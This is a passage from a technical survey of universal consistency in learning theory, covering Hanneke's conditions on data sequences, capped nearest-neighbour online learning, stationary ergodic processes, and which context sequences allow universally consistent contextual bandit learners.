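The lower-bound proof uses levels of the tree where the gap is at least 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and gives the m-th of these a probability proportional to 1/m². Coin flips determine the path. At each node that the sample has missed, the rule can only guess, and with probability at least 1/2 the loss there, times the node's probability, is at least a fixed constant. A finite sample misses infinitely many nodes, so these contributions add up to infinity. With a bounded loss, the gaps cannot grow to offset the shrinking probabilities, so the earlier consistency theorems did not need this condition.

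Functions on [0, 1] with slope at most L have no such tree. Two of them can differ by any amount at the first point, but once that label is fixed, the values of all remaining functions lie within L of it, so later gaps are at most 2L. Functions on the whole line with slope at most L do have such a tree, because successive points can be ever farther apart. So do increasing functions on [0, 1], since each new point can lie to the right of the last, where the function can either keep the same value or take a much larger one.

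When there is no tree, the rule uses half of the sample to play a game like the one for exponential rates. The game stops advancing after finitely many rounds, and each input then has a set of possible labels within a fixed distance of each other. The rule divides the inputs into countably many regions, each with a limited range of labels, and uses the other half of the sample to run MedNet separately in each region.

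The theorem assumes that inputs and labels come from complete separable metric spaces and that the functions' values depend continuously on parameters from a compact set, such as weights between −W and W. The theorem can fail without compactness. For example, the functions on the natural numbers that take values 0, 1, 2, … and are nonzero at only finitely many points have an infinite tree with growing gaps. However, no function in the class matches the path that always chooses the nonzero label, and a rule that memorises labels and predicts 0 elsewhere succeeds on every realizable distribution. Tsir Cohen and colleagues leave open which condition replaces the tree without compactness. They also leave open the agnostic case, where the observed labels may fit no function in the class and so cannot serve as moves in the game.

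## What must the data sequence satisfy if examples are not independent draws?

Suppose that the inputs are the whole numbers in order, X_t = t, and that a coin flip has fixed the label of each number in advance. A learner predicts each label and then sees it. The earlier labels carry no information about the next one, so whatever rule the learner uses, each prediction is wrong with probability 1/2, and after a million steps it has still erred about half the time. The best possible error is zero, since the label is a function of the input, but the learner cannot approach it because no input ever repeats.

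The consistency theorems so far exclude this sequence by assuming independent draws from a fixed distribution. Many real sequences fall between this case and independent draws. A shop's customers change with the season, and a hospital may start to treat a new population while the relation between symptoms and illness stays the same.

### Learning whenever learning is possible

Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, lets the inputs X_1, X_2, … follow any random process and assumes that an unknown function f* labels them without noise, so Y_t = f*(X_t). A rule is universally consistent under a process if, for every measurable f*, its long-run average error goes to zero with probability one.

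Earlier work replaced independence with weaker assumptions that kept the proofs manageable. Hanneke objects that the problem of learning does not require them. Anyone who sets out to learn has already assumed that learning is possible, so Hanneke proposes to assume only that. The goal is then an optimistically universal rule, one that is universally consistent under every process for which some rule is. Such a rule fails only under processes where every other rule fails too. OptiNet has the analogous property across metric spaces.

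### Three conditions on new territory

Let μ̂(A) be the long-run share of time that the process spends in a set A:

μ̂(A) = limsup (as T → ∞) of (1/T) × (number of t ≤ T with X_t in A).

The definition uses the upper limit because the share may never settle down. Three conditions limit how often a process enters new territory:

- C1: whenever the sets A_1 ⊇ A_2 ⊇ A_3 ⊇ … shrink to the empty set, E[μ̂(A_k)] → 0 as k → ∞.
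- C2: whenever the sets A_1, A_2, A_3, … are disjoint, (1/T) |{k : X_t is in A_k for some t ≤ T}| → 0 with probability one.
- C3: |{X_1, X_2, X_3, …}| < ∞ with probability one, so the process visits only finitely many different points.

C1 prevents the process from spending a fixed share of its time in ever more remote sets. C2 allows this as long as the process enters new sets more and more rarely.

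A process that alternates between two points in blocks of length 2, 6, 18, 54 and so on satisfies C3, even though the share of time it has spent at the first point keeps swinging between about 1/4 and 3/4. Independent uniform draws from [0, 1] violate C3 because they never repeat. They satisfy C1 because, by the law of large numbers, μ̂(A) is the length of A, which goes to zero as A shrinks to the empty set.

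A process can satisfy C2 but not C1. Suppose it stays at a point z_1 for one step, at z_2 for two steps, at z_3 for four steps, and so on. It visits only 20 different points in a million steps, so it satisfies C2. But once it reaches z_k, it never leaves the set {z_k, z_(k+1), …}, so the long-run share of steps it spends in that set is 1 for every k. These sets shrink to the empty set as k grows, which violates C1.

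| Sequence | C3 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two points in alternating, growing blocks | yes | yes | yes |
| Independent uniform draws from [0, 1] | no | yes | yes |
| New point whenever the time doubles | no | no | yes |
| 1, 2, 3, … | no | no | no |

C3 implies C1. If the process visits only finitely many points, each eventually drops out of the shrinking sets A_k, so the share μ̂(A_k) is zero for all large enough k.

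C1 implies C2 by a counting argument. Take disjoint sets A_1, A_2, … and let B_k be the union of A_k and all later sets. By time T, the process has entered at most k − 1 of the sets before A_k, and the number it has entered from A_k onward is at most the number of steps it has spent in B_k. So as T grows, the number of sets entered, divided by T, has an upper limit of at most μ̂(B_k). The sets B_k shrink to the empty set as k grows, so under C1 this bound can be made arbitrarily small.

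Every stationary process, meaning one whose probabilities don't change when it is shifted in time, satisfies C1. By Birkhoff's ergodic theorem, the share of time that such a process spends in any set A converges, and the expected value of the limit is P(X_1 ∈ A). These probabilities go to zero along any sequence of sets that shrinks to the empty set. Hanneke extends the argument to every process whose share of time in each set converges. The two-point process above shows that a process can satisfy C1 even if these shares do not converge.

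### Repeated inputs are the only difference between C1 and C2

*Contextual Bandits and Optimistically Universal Learning* (Blanchard, Hanneke and Jaillet, 2023) shows that a sequence satisfies C2 exactly when the inputs left after deleting every repeat of an earlier input satisfy C1. Shares are still measured out of the full T steps, including the deleted ones. The same is true if we keep the first M copies of each input, for any fixed M.

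In the doubling example, 20 of the first million inputs remain after the deletion. The fraction of time steps they occupy goes to zero, so they satisfy C1 even though they keep reaching new regions of the input space.

C1 implies C2 by another counting argument. If C2 fails, there are disjoint sets A_1, A_2, … and an ε > 0 such that, for infinitely many T, the process has entered at least εT of the sets by time T. The first point in each set is new, so it survives the deletion. At most k − 1 of these first points lie outside the union of A_k and all later sets. The surviving inputs therefore keep a share of at least ε in that union for every k, which violates C1. Conversely, suppose C1 fails, so that new points keep arriving at a positive rate in sets that shrink to nothing. We can then partition the space so finely that almost all the distinct points in a long stretch of the sequence fall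 into different pieces. The process therefore enters new pieces at a positive rate, which violates C2.

Continuous measurements with a density never repeat exactly, so for them C1 and C2 are the same condition.

### Freezing the rule or continuing to adapt

Hanneke distinguishes three ways of learning by what the learner still sees after n labelled examples. An inductive learner sees nothing more and must fix its classifier. A self-adaptive learner still sees the new inputs, without their labels, and may revise its classifier. An online learner sees each label after predicting it. For bounded losses, such as the error rate in classification, the results are:

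| Way of learning | Sees after n examples | Condition for universal consistency | Optimistically universal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive | nothing | C1 | only if the input space is countable |
| Self-adaptive | inputs | C1 | exists |
| Online | inputs and labels | C2 | exists |

Random labels show why C1 is necessary for the first two. If C1 fails, we can divide the input space into disjoint sets such that, with positive probability, the sets missed by the first n inputs later receive some positive share of the time, however large n is. Suppose a coin flip decides the label of each set. A learner that sees no labels after the first n can only guess in the missed sets, so its expected long-run error is at least half their expected share. An online learner has to guess only on its first visit to each set. If C2 holds, these first visits make up a vanishing share of the time. If C2 fails,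 first visits cause a positive long-run error for some labelling.

C1 is also sufficient, but analysing the usual learning methods does not prove this. Hanneke's counterexample for the single-nearest-neighbour rule is a process on [0, 1] that runs in epochs. In the fifth epoch, four inputs in five are uniform draws from the right half of the interval, and the other is the next point of a fine grid on the left half. In the sixth epoch, the halves swap roles, and five inputs in six are uniform draws. Later epochs continue this pattern. Grid points have label 0 and all other points have label 1. Since grid points make up an ever smaller share of the sequence, the classifier that always predicts 1 has a long-run error of zero.

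The fourth epoch ends after 3,630 inputs and the fifth after about 66 million. When the fifth ends, the left half contains about 13 million grid points with label 0 and fewer than 3,630 examples with label 1, so a nearest-neighbour rule frozen then predicts 0 on more than 99.9 percent of the left half. The sixth epoch has about 2.6 × 10^16 inputs, most of them from the left half with label 1. The same happens in every second epoch afterwards, and the frozen rule's long-run error is above 0.999. Hanneke notes that k-nearest-neighbour rules, kernel rules and support vector machines with the usual kernels fail on similar examples.

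Choosing the lowest training error does not help either. Compare the correct constant classifier with one that predicts 0 on the left half and 1 on the right:

| Classifier | Error on the first 3,630 inputs | Error on the first 66 million |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0 on the left half, 1 on the right | 0.99 | 0.00005 |

The second classifier is nearly perfect on the whole sample but useless in the long run. Hanneke's rule therefore scores each candidate by its largest average error over initial segments of the sample, from some minimum length up to n. If that minimum length is 3,630, the constant classifier scores 0.25 and the second classifier scores 0.99.

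The rule takes its candidates from a countable list of simple functions and considers more of them as n grows. In the plane, for example, these functions can be constant on pieces formed from finitely many discs with rational centres and radii. The same list works for every C1 process and every measurable f*, because it always contains functions whose long-run disagreement with f* is as small as we like.

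The rule that proves sufficiency varies with the process, because its minimum length and number of candidates must be chosen to suit it. No single inductive rule works for every C1 process on [0, 1], or on any other uncountable complete separable space. Suppose that one input in k is a uniform draw with label 0, and all the others are the point 0 with label 1. If this continues forever, a rule's long-run error vanishes only if the rule eventually predicts 0 on most of the interval. Once it does, the process can switch to uniform draws with label 1 and continue until the earlier inputs are a tiny fraction of the sequence. The labels still come from a fixed function, which is 0 only at the countably many points drawn earlier. Repeating this with larger and larger k gives a C1 process on which, for infinitely many n, the rule frozen after n examples is wrong a fixed share of the time.

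A self-adaptive learner can detect such a switch because checking whether two classifiers disagree on an input requires no labels. For each pair of candidates, Hanneke's self-adaptive rule computes the largest average disagreement over any initial segment of the labelled sample and compares it with the same quantity for all inputs so far. If the two differ by more than a set tolerance, the labelled sample is a poor guide for choosing among so many candidates, and the rule switches to a shorter list. In the example, "always 1" and "1 only at the point 0" disagree on one in k early inputs but on almost every later one. Hanneke proves that this rule is optimistically universal and remarks that very few commonly used methods adjust to the unlabelled inputs they receive after training.

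On a countable space, memorising labels is an optimistically universal inductive rule. Hanneke also proves that on an infinite input space no statistical test can reliably decide from the data whether a process permits universal learning, so a user has to assume that it does.

### An online rule with a restricted memory

Hanneke showed that C2 is necessary for online learning and sufficient for countable input spaces, but left the general case open. In 2021 he offered $5,000 for settling whether an optimistically universal online rule exists and $1,000 for settling whether C2 is sufficient.

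*Universal Online Learning with Bounded Loss* (2021) reduced both questions to binary classification. The single-nearest-neighbour rule was a natural candidate because, on the line, it learns every finite union of intervals under every process that permits universal learning. But measurable sets can be far more complicated than these unions.

Blanchard (2022) proved in *Universal Online Learning* that the nearest-neighbour rule fails on some processes that satisfy C2. Using k_n neighbours also fails if k_n grows more slowly than n/(log n)^(1+δ) for some δ > 0. These rules fail because a few misleading examples can be the nearest neighbours of arbitrarily many later inputs. For example, suppose the inputs are 0, 1, 1/3, 1/9, 1/27, …, and the point 0 has label 0 while all the others have label 1. Each new input is closer to 0 than to any other earlier input, so the nearest-neighbour rule predicts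 0 and is wrong every time.

Blanchard's remedy is to delete an example from memory once it has served as the nearest neighbour twice. In the sequence above, the rule errs at 1 and at 1/3 and then forgets the point 0. The nearest remaining neighbour of 1/9 is 1/3, which has the correct label, and the rule makes no further errors. (This sequence violates C2, so other labellings of it defeat every rule. Blanchard's counterexample produces the same overuse within a process that satisfies C2.)

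The cap limits how many errors any one example can cause. With a cap of two, if the rule errs on 10 percent of T inputs, at least T/20 different examples must have caused those errors. Blanchard shows that a persistent error rate would require the process to keep entering new sets of some partition at a positive rate, which C2 rules out. So the capped rule is universally consistent under every C2 process, on every separable metric space and for every bounded loss. This answers both of Hanneke's questions. The same result holds for any fixed cap of at least two.

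The rule is also optimistically universal for weak consistency, where the expected average error must go to zero. The corresponding condition on the process requires the expected number of sets entered, divided by T, to go to zero. More processes satisfy this condition than satisfy C2, but the same rule works for all of them.

### Noisy and adversarial labels

The capped rule copies one label at a time, so it cannot average out noise. With noisy labels, the goal becomes to do at least as well as every fixed function. For every measurable f,

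limsup (as T → ∞) of (1/T) Σ [ℓ(Ŷ_t, Y_t) − ℓ(f(X_t), Y_t)] ≤ 0

must hold with probability one, where Ŷ_t is the prediction and ℓ the loss. The labels may depend on the past in any way, and an opponent who knows the algorithm may even choose them. In classification the learner then has to randomise. An opponent who could foresee each prediction would make a deterministic learner wrong every time, while either "always 0" or "always 1" errs at most half the time.

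A standard method, which Hanneke also uses, handles any labels at all for a countable list of functions g_1, g_2, g_3, …. Give g_i the starting weight p_i = 6/(π²i²), so that the weights add up to one. After each step, multiply the weight of every function that erred by a constant b below 1. Predict with a function drawn at random in proportion to the current weights. For every i and T, and whatever the labels, the expected average error is at most

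[ln(1/b)/(1 − b)] × (average error of g_i) + ln(1/p_i)/((1 − b)T).

With b = 0.99, the factor in front is 1.005. For the thousandth function on the list, the last term is about 1,430/T, which is 0.0014 after a million steps.

If b approaches 1 slowly, the learner eventually does as well as every function on the list. Under C1, Hanneke's countable list contains functions as close as we like to any measurable function, so the learner does as well as every measurable function. This argument is not enough for C2 processes, because an input can return so often that no function on the list is good enough there. Blanchard and colleagues suggest using a separate learner for such inputs and a list for the rest. They credit Blanchard and Jaillet (2023) with the complete answer. For many label spaces, including any finite set, an optimistically universal rule exists even when the labels are adversarial,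 and it succeeds on the same processes as with noiseless labels.

### Why unbounded losses require C3

If the loss is unbounded, even rare mistakes on new points can make the overall loss large, as in the earlier example of infinite risk. Suppose that a process can visit infinitely many points z_1, z_2, z_3, …. For each point, choose a number G_i so large that the first visit, if there is one, almost certainly happens before step G_i. A coin flip decides whether the label at z_i is 0 or 2G_i. Whatever the rule predicts on the first visit, at least one of the two labels gives a loss of G_i or more, so the rule incurs such a loss with probability at least 1/2. If the visit happens before step G_i, this single loss lifts the average loss above 1. If the process keeps finding new points, this happens repeatedly.

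On uncountable spaces the same argument works with regions in place of points, so universal learning is impossible even with independent uniform draws from [0, 1]. If C3 holds, a learner that memorises labels makes finitely many mistakes, each with a finite loss, so its average loss goes to zero. *Universal Online Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) established this simple form of the condition and concluded that memorisation is optimistically universal. Hanneke had already shown that for unbounded losses the same condition determines when each of the three ways of learning is possible.

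### Stationary ergodic processes

Earlier statistical work on dependent data usually assumed mixing, which limits how long dependence lasts. Kernel and histogram estimates are consistent under various mixing conditions, but no available statistical procedure can verify these conditions. *Strongly-Consistent Nonparametric Forecasting and Regression for Stationary Ergodic Sequences* (Yakowitz, Györfi and colleagues, 1999) surveys what remains possible if the process is only stationary and ergodic. Ergodic means that long-run frequencies are the same in every run. For example, picking one of two differently biased coins at random and flipping it forever produces a stationary sequence that is not ergodic.

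One question is whether a learner can forecast the value X_0 at a fixed time 0 as it sees further and further into the past. For binary sequences, Ornstein constructed an estimate that converges with probability one to the expected value of X_0 given the entire past. Algoet extended the result to real numbers. Morvai and colleagues later found a simpler algorithm, but it needs too much data to be feasible.

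A forecaster in practice has a different task, since the value to predict changes as the data grow. Bailey and Ryabko proved that no estimate of the expected value of X_(n+1), given the observations up to time n, converges with probability one for every stationary ergodic process, even if only binary processes are considered. Weak consistency is possible because, by stationarity, the error of Ornstein's estimate with n past values has the same distribution whenever the forecast is made, so large errors become improbable as n grows. But each forecast is made at a new time, and large errors can recur infinitely often, as they do for the artificial rule in the opening section. The average forecast error over time still goes to zero with probability one.

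The other question is whether a learner can estimate the regression function η when the pairs (X_t, Y_t) are stationary and ergodic. In 1999 Nobel proved that no procedure succeeds for every such process, even if we ask only for weak consistency, and even if the labels lie between 0 and 1. The same is true of classification with binary labels. Stationary processes satisfy C1, but this does not contradict Hanneke's theorem, because that theorem assumes the labels are a function of the inputs. Here the labels are noisy, and the noise in nearby examples may be dependent, so averaging need not cancel it quickly. By the ergodic theorem, the average label in any fixed cube converges to its expected value, but the theorem does not bound how fast. For a histogram rule that shrinks its cubes on some schedule, there can therefore be a process whose averages converge too slowly for that schedule.

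Nobel's theorem does not contradict the guarantee for adversarial labels either. Suppose that the input is always the same and the labels alternate between 0 and 1, starting with either at random. This process is stationary and ergodic, and η is 1/2. Once an online learner picks up the alternation, it can predict every label correctly, whereas predicting η gives an average squared error of 0.25. The learner does at least as well as η, but its predictions never approach η.

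Estimating η becomes possible again if the user knows a bound on its slope. Yakowitz and colleagues divide the space into cubes and repeatedly halve their sides. Their estimate at x starts from the average label in the largest cube around x and adds the change in the average at each refinement, with the k-th change limited to between −L/2^k and L/2^k. If L is large enough for the slope bound, the true changes never exceed these limits. With L = 1/2, which is enough for a slope of at most 1 on the line, all refinements beyond the tenth together add an error of at most 0.001. Only the averages up to the tenth refinement then have to be accurate, and the ergodic theorem ensures that they eventually are. The number of refinements may grow as fast as the user likes, because the limits make the effect of the finest and noisiest cubes negligible. The estimate converges to η with probability one,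 but without a mixing condition Yakowitz and colleagues cannot guarantee any rate.

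## Can a learner that sees only its own rewards be consistent for every reward mechanism?

The online learner in the previous section sees the correct label after each prediction. In many decisions, the learner gets less information. A shop that recommends a product sees whether the customer buys it, but not whether another product would have sold. A doctor sees only the outcome of the treatment the patient received. Statisticians call such problems contextual bandits, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", whose payout a gambler can discover only by playing.

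In round t, the learner observes a context X_t, such as a customer's purchase history, and chooses an action from a fixed set. It then receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The reward mechanism gives the distribution of the reward for each action and context, and it does not change over time. The expected reward of action a in context x is r̄(a, x).

This is partial feedback, because the learner sees only the outcome of its own choice. Classification gives full feedback, since the learner sees the correct label and can compute the loss of every possible prediction. The difference disappears when there are two labels and the reward is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the wrong one, because a reward of 0 shows that the other label was correct. With ten labels, a reward of 0 rules out only one of them.

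A learner with partial feedback must sometimes choose actions that look worse. Suppose that, in every context, action A gives a reward of 0.5 and action B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. A learner tries each action once and then always takes the one with the higher average reward so far. With probability 0.2, B gives 0 on its only trial. B's average then stays at 0, so the learner never chooses B again and loses an average of 0.3 per round forever. Under full feedback, the learner would have seen B's later rewards and corrected the mistake.

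### Consistency for a learner that acts

A policy is a fixed map from contexts to actions. Let r_t(a) be the reward that action a would bring in round t, and let â_t be the learner's choice. The learner is consistent if, for every measurable policy π,

limsup (as T → ∞) of (1/T) Σ [r_t(π(X_t)) − r_t(â_t)] ≤ 0

with probability one. In the long run, its average reward is then at least that of any fixed policy. It is universally consistent if this holds for every reward mechanism.

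The definition compares the learner with every policy because there may be no best one. If action n gives reward 1 − 1/n for n = 1, 2, 3, …, every action is worse than the next. A consistent learner must do at least as well as each action in the long run, so its average reward must approach 1.

The results below assume that the reward mechanism stays fixed. Blanchard, Hanneke and Jaillet (2023) showed in *Adversarial Rewards in Universal Learning for Contextual Bandits* that fewer context sequences are learnable when rewards can change.

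### A simple rule for independent contexts

Suppose that the contexts are independent draws from one distribution on lists of d numbers, and that there are K actions. The following rule keeps a separate file of examples for each action. In round t:

1. With probability t^(−1/3), it explores. It picks an action uniformly at random and stores the context and the reward in that action's file.
2. Otherwise, it estimates the expected reward of each action by averaging the rewards of the k stored contexts nearest to X_t in that action's file. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

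Let r̂(a, x) be the estimate for action a in context x. Suppose that a* is the best action at x and that â has the highest estimate. The loss from choosing â is

r̄(a*, x) − r̄(â, x) = [r̄(a*, x) − r̂(a*, x)] + [r̂(a*, x) − r̂(â, x)] + [r̂(â, x) − r̄(â, x)].

The middle bracket is at most zero, because â has the highest estimate. The other two are at most the estimation errors for a* and â, which are two different actions whenever there is a loss at all. An exploration round costs at most 1. The expected loss in round t is therefore at most

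t^(−1/3) + Σ E|r̂(a, X_t) − r̄(a, X_t)|, summed over the K actions.

The first term is the loss from exploring. The sum of t^(−1/3) over T rounds is about 1.5 T^(2/3), so the learner explores in about 15,000 of the first million rounds, or 1.5 percent, and this share keeps falling as T grows.

The second term goes to zero by Stone's theorem. The random choices in an exploration round ignore the context, so the examples in each file are independent draws from the original distribution, and the expected reward r̄(a, ·) is their regression function. With two actions, each file holds about 7,500 examples after a million rounds, and it grows without limit. If k also grows without limit, but more slowly than the file, the average estimation error of each action goes to zero for every reward mechanism.

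This gives convergence in expectation. For convergence with probability one, we can use the strong consistency of nearest-neighbour estimates, which means that the estimation error goes to zero on almost every run. The individual rewards still vary randomly, but Azuma's inequality, a version of Hoeffding's for sums whose terms may depend on the past, shows that this variation averages out. After a million rounds, the probability that it shifts the average by more than 0.004 is below 0.001.

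The rule ignores the rewards from about 985,000 of the first million rounds because Stone's theorem does not apply to them directly. Outside exploration, the learner sees an action's reward only in contexts where the action already looked good. These contexts depend on earlier rewards, so they are not independent draws. Proving consistency for a rule that used these rewards would need a separate argument.

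The exponent 1/3 is not essential. Exploration must become rare so that the loss it causes vanishes, but it must continue forever so that the files keep growing.

| Probability of exploring in round t | Expected exploration rounds in the first million | Consistent for every mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50,000 | no |
| t^(−1/3) | about 15,000 | yes |
| t^(−1/2) | about 2,000 | yes |
| 1/t | about 14 | yes |
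| 1/t² | fewer than 2 | no |

A learner that explores with probability 1/t in round t collects only about 14 exploration examples in a million rounds. The consistency guarantee holds only because that count eventually reaches 100 and then 1,000, after an astronomically long time. No exploration schedule guarantees a rate of convergence. Binary classification is a contextual bandit with two actions, so by the slow-rate theorem every rule has a reward mechanism on which its loss shrinks as slowly as we like.

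### What earlier work assumed about the rewards

The simple rule belongs to a familiar family that Arya and Yang (2019) call annealed ε-greedy. The learner takes the action that looks best, except with a small probability ε that shrinks over time. Their paper, *Randomized Allocation with Nonparametric Estimation for Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits with Delayed Rewards*, studies rewards that arrive late, as when the next patient needs treatment before the last one's outcome is known.

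Later work builds on Yang and Zhu (2002), *Randomized Allocation with nonparametric estimation for a multi-armed bandit problem with covariates*. Their strategy combines randomised choices with nonparametric estimates of the rewards, such as histograms. With probability one, the ratio of its total reward to that of choosing the best action in every round tends to one. *Nonparametric Bandits with Covariates* (Rigollet and Zeevi, 2010) credits Yang and Zhu with the first contextual bandit result that went beyond parametric models.

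Yang and Zhu assumed that the expected reward of each action is a continuous function of the context. Continuity makes it possible for the estimates to become accurate at all contexts at once, which may not happen without it. Suppose contexts are uniform on [0, 1] and an action's expected reward jumps from 0 to 1 inside a histogram cell. The estimate has one value for the whole cell, so it is off by at least 1/2 on one side of the jump at every sample size. But as the sample grows, the cell narrows and the share of contexts that fall into it shrinks toward zero. The bound on the simple rule's loss depends only on the error averaged over contexts, so the jump does not affect it in the limit.

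Although this step looks short, Blanchard and colleagues knew of no earlier proof of universal consistency for contextual bandits, even for independent contexts. Researchers had mostly wanted rates, which require assumptions about the rewards. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) still treats two such assumptions as standard. One is that expected rewards are smooth in the context, and the other is a margin condition, which limits how often the two actions' expected rewards are nearly equal.

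Another approach, taken in *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), is to assume that the true expected reward belongs to a class of functions of context and action that the user specifies. For some classes, any algorithm's total loss must still grow in proportion to the number of actions. One way to avoid this is to describe each action by a list of features and assume that the reward is linear in them, while its dependence on the context can be as complicated as a neural network allows. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) also assumes that the class contains the true reward function, and that the contexts are drawn independently.

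### The size of the action set

Blanchard and colleagues drop all of these assumptions, including the independence of the contexts. They ask which context sequences allow a universally consistent learner. For bounded rewards, the answer depends only on how many actions there are:

- If the number of actions is finite and at least two, universal consistency is possible exactly when the contexts satisfy C2, the condition that the sequence enters new sets of any partition ever more rarely.
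- If there are infinitely many actions that one can number 1, 2, 3, …, it is possible exactly under C1, the stricter condition that the sequence spends hardly any time in ever more remote sets.
- If the action set is uncountable, like the interval [0, 1], it is impossible for every sequence.

An optimistically universal rule exists in each case, although in the last one this is trivially true because there is nothing to learn.

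C2 is necessary because noiseless classification can be written as a contextual bandit. For any function f that labels each context 0 or 1, we can give action a_1 the reward f(x), action a_0 the reward 1 − f(x), and every other action the reward 0. A learner that is consistent for these rewards must choose the action that matches f(X_t) in almost every round. Its choices would then predict the labels and solve the classification problem, which is impossible without C2.

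The doubling sequence from the previous section, which stays at each new point z_k twice as long as at the one before, satisfies C2 but not C1. Suppose there are infinitely many actions, and at each point exactly one gives reward 1 and all others give 0.

With ten actions, a learner can try them one after another, wasting at most nine steps at each point and so at most 180 of the first million or so. With infinitely many actions, we can make the rewarded one harder to find. The sequence stays at z_k for N = 2^(k−1) steps, so we can draw the rewarded action at random from the first 2N actions. Even if the learner tries a new action at every step, the probability that it has found the right one by step j is at most j/(2N). On average, it collects at most about a quarter of the available reward at each point, while the policy that plays the right action at each point collects all of it.

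The same argument works for every sequence that violates C1. Blanchard and colleagues prove that for any such sequence, the contexts can be partitioned into sets B_1, B_2, B_3, …, each with a number N_i, so that with positive probability a fixed share of the rounds falls into sets visited fewer than N_i times so far. The rewarded action for B_i can then be any of 2N_i candidates, and the learner has had at most N_i chances to find it.

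Here partial feedback makes fewer sequences learnable. With full feedback, the learner would see the rewarded action after one step at each point. Blanchard and Jaillet showed that classification with infinitely many labels is possible under C2, even with noise.

C1 is enough because it lets the countable list of functions from the previous section serve as a list of policies. For any policy π, the list contains policies that disagree with π only on an arbitrarily small share of the rounds. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so following such a policy instead of π lowers the average reward by at most that share. The learner therefore only has to do as well as every policy on the list.

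It can do so by treating each policy as an action, with an algorithm called EXP3. This algorithm keeps a weight for each option and chooses at random, with a preference for heavier ones. It cannot see the rewards of the other options, so it corrects for how often it chooses each one by dividing the observed reward by the probability of the choice. For example, an option with probability 0.1 that pays 0.6 receives a credit of 6 when chosen and 0 otherwise, so its average credit is the correct 0.6. With K options, the expected total loss over T rounds is at most

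2√(T K ln K).

For ten options, this is an average of about 0.1 per round after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million.

Since the list is infinite, the learner periodically restarts the algorithm with more policies. The i-th period lasts i³ rounds and includes the first i policies, so after a million rounds the learner is in its 45th period. The bound for period i is about 2√(ln i)/i per round, which is 0.09 for i = 45 and goes to zero as i grows. Blanchard and colleagues get convergence with probability one by using a variant of EXP3 whose guarantee holds with high probability, not only on average.

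No learner can be consistent for every reward mechanism when the action set is uncountable. Suppose the actions are the numbers in [0, 1]. Draw one of them, a*, from the uniform distribution, and let the reward be 1 for a* and 0 for every other action, in every context. Until the learner chooses a*, it sees only zeros, so it makes the choices it would make if every reward were zero. These choices do not depend on a*, so each equals a* with probability zero. There are only countably many rounds, so the probability that the learner ever finds a* is also zero.

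This is an average over the random draw of a*, so for some fixed a*, the learner almost surely never finds it. The policy that always chooses a* earns 1 in every round, and the learner earns nothing. The argument makes no use of the contexts, so it applies even if every round has the same context. (Some exotic uncountable sets carry no distribution that gives each single action probability zero. The learner's choices then almost surely lie in a countable set, and a* can be any action outside it.)

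Under full feedback, a learner can be universally consistent even with uncountably many possible labels, because it sees each label after its prediction. Stone's theorem, for example, covers labels that can be any real number in an interval.

### What continuity restores

The proof for uncountable sets relies on a reward that appears at one action and vanishes right next to it. But a drug dose of 5.01 milligrams should work about as well as one of 5 milligrams. This suggests assuming that the expected reward in each context is a continuous function of the action. Under this assumption, Blanchard and colleagues show that universal consistency is possible under C1 for every infinite action set with a distance defined on it, as long as some countable set of actions comes arbitrarily close to every action.

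The learner can again use a countable list of policies. Under C1, for any policy π, this list contains policies whose actions are close to those of π in almost all rounds. But closeness may not be enough, because if the reward at x is a spike of width 0.001 around π(x), an action at distance 0.01 gets no reward. For a tolerance δ, consider the set of contexts x in which some action within distance ε of π(x) has a reward at least δ lower than that of π(x). By continuity, each context leaves this set once ε is small enough, so the set shrinks to the empty set as ε goes to zero. Under C1, very few rounds therefore have contexts in this set when ε is small.

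Requiring the reward functions to be continuous is not enough to make learning possible on all C2 sequences. In the doubling sequence, the reward at z_k can be a spike at one of 2^k places in [0, 1], narrow enough that the spikes at different places do not overlap. Each reward function is continuous, but the learner still has the same problem of finding a hidden action.

Uniform continuity prevents this, because it sets one limit for all contexts on how much the expected reward can change over a given distance. Suppose the expected reward has a slope of at most 1 on [0, 1]. In every context, one of the 50 actions 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, …, 0.99 is then within 0.01 of the best action. The learner again has finitely many actions to choose from, and restricting itself to them lowers the best expected reward by at most 0.01. This works for totally bounded action sets, meaning those that finitely many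 balls of any given radius can cover. With uniform continuity and such an action set, universal consistency is possible under C2.

The real line is not totally bounded. With slopes of at most 1, a reward peak of height 1 can sit at any of the points 0, 2, 4, 6, … without overlapping its neighbours, so the rewarded action can hide among infinitely many candidates and the condition is C1. For bounded rewards, the conditions are:

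| Action set | Any rewards | Continuous in the action | Uniformly continuous in the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite, at least two actions | C2 | C2 | C2 |
| Natural numbers | C1 | C1 | C1 |
| Rational numbers in [0, 1] | C1 | C1 | C2 |
| Interval [0, 1] | impossible | C1 | C2 |
| Real line | impossible | C1 | C1 |

These assumptions concern how the reward changes with the action. In every column, the reward can depend on the context in any way. Yang and Zhu instead assumed that it is continuous in the context, and they did not need continuity in the action because their action set is finite.

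### What unbounded rewards cost

If rewards have no upper limit, the condition for every countable action set with at least two actions becomes C3, which requires the sequence to visit only finitely many different contexts. For uncountable action sets, universal consistency remains impossible without continuity, and with continuity it also requires C3.

Under C3, it is enough to run a separate learner for each context. Contexts that appear only finitely often lose only a finite amount of reward in total, which vanishes in the average. Every other context appears infinitely often, so its learner has enough rounds to find good actions.

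C3 is necessary because a single missed reward on a first visit can dominate the average, much as with unbounded losses under full feedback.

Uniform continuity does not help either. The proof is unusual in that it uses two actions with the same expected reward. In the i-th new region of contexts, action a_0 always gives reward M_i, and action a_1 gives 0 or 2M_i with equal probability. Whichever action the learner takes, the other would have given M_i more with probability 1/2. M_i grows so fast that this round outweighs all earlier ones, so the learner falls behind one of the two constant policies infinitely often.

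Yet no learner could have done better, since both actions are equally good in advance. Consistency is defined using the rewards actually drawn. The difference between drawn and expected rewards averages out when rewards are bounded, but it may not when they are unbounded, so the learner in this example fails the definition because of bad luck.

### One rule for all learnable sequences

For finitely many actions, we still need to construct a rule that works under every C2 sequence. Neither method so far does this. A list of policies can fail when contexts recur often, as it can under full feedback. Running a separate learner for each context fails when contexts never recur, as with independent uniform draws from [0, 1], because each learner then gets only one round.

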